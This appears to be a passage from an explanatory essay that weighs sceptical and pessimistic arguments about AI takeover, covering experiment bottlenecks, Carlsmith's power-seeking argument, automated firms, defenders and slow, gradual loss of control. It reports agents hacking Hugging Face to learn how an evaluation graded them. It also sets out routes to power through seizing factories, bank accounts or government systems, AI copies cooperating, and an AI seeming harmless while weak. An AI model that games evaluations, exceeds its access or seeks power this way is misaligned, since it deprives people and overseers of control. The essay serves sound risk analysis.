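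The contrast between improving a technology and creating one seems real, but the figure of 30 years has little support. The historical gaps include long periods when few people worked on the technology or were willing to pay for it. The post also assumed that robots could only follow preprogrammed courses, but Figure's robots have since tidied homes they had never been in.

### Fewer tests and faster ones

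In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't deny that it would have to wait for some experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the book's online supplement, illustrates Amdahl's law with a shopping trip. Travelling faster shortens the trip only until choosing the groceries takes up most of the time.

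Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very fast thinker to notice when it is waiting on experiments and find ways to wait less. It could rely on old observations, run quicker tests, and run many tests at once. It could also use one experiment to study several questions, even if the results took a lot of thinking to untangle. Engineers do something similar with space probes. Because every launch is expensive, they pack in as many experiments as they can, along with general-purpose equipment that they can control from Earth.

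A designer can skip a test by building something that works whatever the answer is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. This is easy when there are only two possibilities. Ten separate yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a single device is unlikely to suit them all.

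Their example of people removing such delays is the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. A sceptic could cite the same history, since the researchers presumably needed much of the first 11 years to develop those methods. A faster thinker might have shortened that period a great deal, but the project doesn't show by how much.

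Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology that nanotechnology must be possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also in the supplement, describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Engineers might improve on such machines because they can start a design from scratch, while evolution can only make small changes to what already exists.

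Yudkowsky and Soares treat the time needed to invent such machines as a separate question, and one of their examples shows why. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that physics would allow all the books in the world to fit into a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide. After more than six decades of heavy investment in making electronics smaller, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is still nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds only 1/57 as much.

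They would answer that people did all that work at human speed, and they expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast. At that speed, it could do about 55 years of thinking during a two-day wait for a delivery. The extra thinking should make its next design much better, but it still wouldn't know from thinking alone whether the last one worked.

### Tools that already exist

An AI could also gain power without inventing anything. It could take control of existing tools without permission, or people could give it control because they profit from its work. The sceptical argument is strongest against gaining power through invention, since a new tool needs materials, equipment and tests that people have already provided for existing tools.

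In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents needed no new machines or factory to do this. But they did not gain much power, because reading a company's files does not give control of the company, and people discovered the hack.

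An AI that wants existing equipment to do something new still needs physical inputs. *Contra EY* quotes a reader's comment that no factory in the world could simply switch to making whatever an AI wanted. Even the most automated factories make a particular set of products, and somebody has to adjust the machines before they can make anything else. People also still bring in materials and finish or test the goods. A chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make even when all the specialised machinery is ready.

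An AI that took over a chip factory could not have an army of robots by the following month. But it could gain influence without changing the machines, because whoever controls the factory can decide who gets the chips. A company's bank account or a government's computer systems are also useful from the first day to whoever controls them.

*Contra EY* also points out that an AI that wanted to survive would need people for a long time, since millions of them supply its electricity and spare parts. This gives the AI a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge, just as dictators depend on farmers and engineers without giving them power.

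### Authority and trust

People can be very powerful without being exceptionally clever. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, remarks that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, with many people like him, built an empire.

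Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and ambitions, but he argues that companies train AI for tasks such as programming, which have little to do with gaining power. A reader replied that human physicists and politicians lack each other's skills, while a single AI could have both sets and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Such a system is possible, but it would still have to earn somebody's trust or find a way to do without it.

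Companies might provide the trust. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. Investors would pay for the firms' factories, and customers would pay for their products. This is much less dramatic than a secret nanotechnology project, but it could leave machines in control of much of the economy.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also expects people to put powerful AI to work because it is useful. He does not rely on a fast takeoff or on one AI dominating all the others. He uses "intelligence" for cognitive ability alone, and agrees with the sceptics that it is not a full explanation of human dominance. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he observes, but the fate of the mice was never in their hands. His argument is that by 2070:

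1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. AI that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of the AI in use will seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth.
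5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six claims being true at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later, and called the first estimate highly unstable. Modest changes in the probability of each claim can more than double the result. If each claim had a 60 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 5 percent. At 70 percent each, it would be about 12 percent.

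A shortage of physical inputs affects this argument mainly where AI has to take power from nearly everyone. Even there, the shortage would protect people less than in the nanotechnology scenario, because businesses would already have given the systems computers, money and access to laboratories, expecting to become more powerful themselves. *Control Inversion*, an essay linked in the newsletter *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it.

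### Who decides what AI controls

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become far more capable, but think people can decide how much power to give it. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Since they expect businesses to take decades to adopt AI fully, they think society will have time to learn which decisions it can safely hand over.

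They have defended this view several times in 2026. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan was interviewed about whether past technologies can guide how we deal with AI. In July, he told a conference of AI researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that the view holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. He also urged the researchers to set clear boundaries on what they let AI do.

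This is a better answer to the handover of power than the shortage of factories, because it concerns the people who would hand it over. But it holds only if those people keep control even when they would gain by giving it up. A company that has someone check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't. Laws can remove this pressure by requiring every company to keep the checks, as they often do in aviation and medicine. Where no such law exists, adoption can be quick, as it has been in Anthropic's own research.

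### Better-equipped defenders

An AI trying to take power would face opponents with tools of their own. A stranger with a rifle could have terrorised a medieval town, but a modern police force would soon stop him. Vinding thinks advanced technology makes a quick takeover less likely, partly because everyone else would be closer to any limits on capability, leaving a newcomer less room to surpass them. Society may also have learned more about the risks of technology, including AI, and how to counter them.

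Defenders could have AI too. If many companies and governments had systems of nearly equal ability, none could easily overpower the rest, and some could watch the others for signs of trouble. This works less well if one company has a much better system than everyone else. It also works badly if the defenders all rent copies of the same AI they are defending against, because the copies might share faults or cooperate with one another.

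Yudkowsky and Soares would answer, as they do in If Anyone Builds It, that the limits Vinding mentions need not be close to human ability. The disagreement is therefore partly about how large a lead one system could build before others caught up, and partly about whether people could trust the AI on their own side.

An advanced society also has more to defend. A medieval town had no electricity grid and got its food from nearby, whereas a modern city depends on networks that can fail all at once.

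### When one link breaks

The economist Charles Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. An economy has to improve nearly all of its tasks to become much richer, but damage to a single task can do great harm. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, record cold made its rubber seals brittle, they leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Better computers or a more skilful crew would not have saved it.

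The formula for combining inputs shows the same asymmetry. The table gives the change in output when only one of an economy's ten equally important tasks changes.

| σ | The task improves without limit | The task falls to a tenth | The task stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +5% | −74% | −100% |
| 0.5 | +11% | −47% | −100% |
| 0.75 | +37% | −28% | −100% |
| 2 | No limit | −13% | −19% |

When σ is low, the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Sceptics who rely on a low σ to predict modest benefits should therefore also expect the economy to be fragile. When tasks replace one another easily, as in the bottom row, AI could bring enormous benefits, and losing one task would do limited damage.

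Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering. By his reasoning, it would not make the economy much more productive, because people would still have to do most other tasks. But it might help a malicious person attack the financial system. *Contra EY* plays down such dangers, arguing that AI only somewhat increases the risk of harm that people can already do. This doesn't follow, because very few people may have both the skill and the wish to do harm, and AI could give the skill to many more.

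The table leaves out how quickly people can repair the damage. If a task on which everything depends stops for one week in a year, the economy loses about 2 percent of that year's output, or less if companies have inventory or can turn to another supplier. A stoppage is a catastrophe only if the damage lasts or spreads, or if people die before anyone can repair it.

Harmful plans can also fail because of a single step. For instance, the nanotechnology scenario fails if the laboratories turn down the order. The asymmetry can therefore favor defenders too. It favors attackers most when they need only one step and can carry it out with existing tools.

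### Slow disasters

Kelly ends his essay by telling readers that because thinkism doesn't work, "you can relax". That would be reasonable if the only danger were a disaster within days, but one that takes 20 years can be just as bad for the people alive at the end of it. If companies and governments handed AI a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, AI would be making more than half of all their decisions within seven years and 88 percent after 20, although no single year would look like a takeover.

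A summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk from Princeton (2026) suggests that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with the existential risks of AI. But the delay applies to growth, and Jones argues that some of the dangers could arrive long before most of the benefits.

Extra time is useful only if people notice the problem and act. The time they have to act is the length of the takeover minus the time they take to notice it and agree on a response. If a takeover lasts three years, and people notice it after six months and agree how to stop it within another six, they have two years left to do so. If it lasts ten years, and they notice it after eight and argue for two, they have no time left.

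New power stations and data centers show up in satellite images, as Horinger did, so an AI that depended on an industrial explosion could hardly keep it secret. A gradual transfer of decisions inside companies is harder to see, and the people best placed to report it may be making money from it. Carlsmith adds that an AI that sought power would work against attempts to stop it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which does not try to avoid the cleanup. Such an AI would have good reason to seem harmless while it was still weak.

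Narayanan and Kapoor have a point when they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and recover from them. Spare equipment and backup suppliers help even if nobody saw the danger coming, though they offer less protection against an opponent that adapts. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

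The incidents of 2026 were visible, and people responded. Kapoor and Narayanan describe warnings about existential risk reaching a wider public and growing calls to slow AI development, including Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". Companies and governments would still have to agree on what a slower pace meant and then keep to it.
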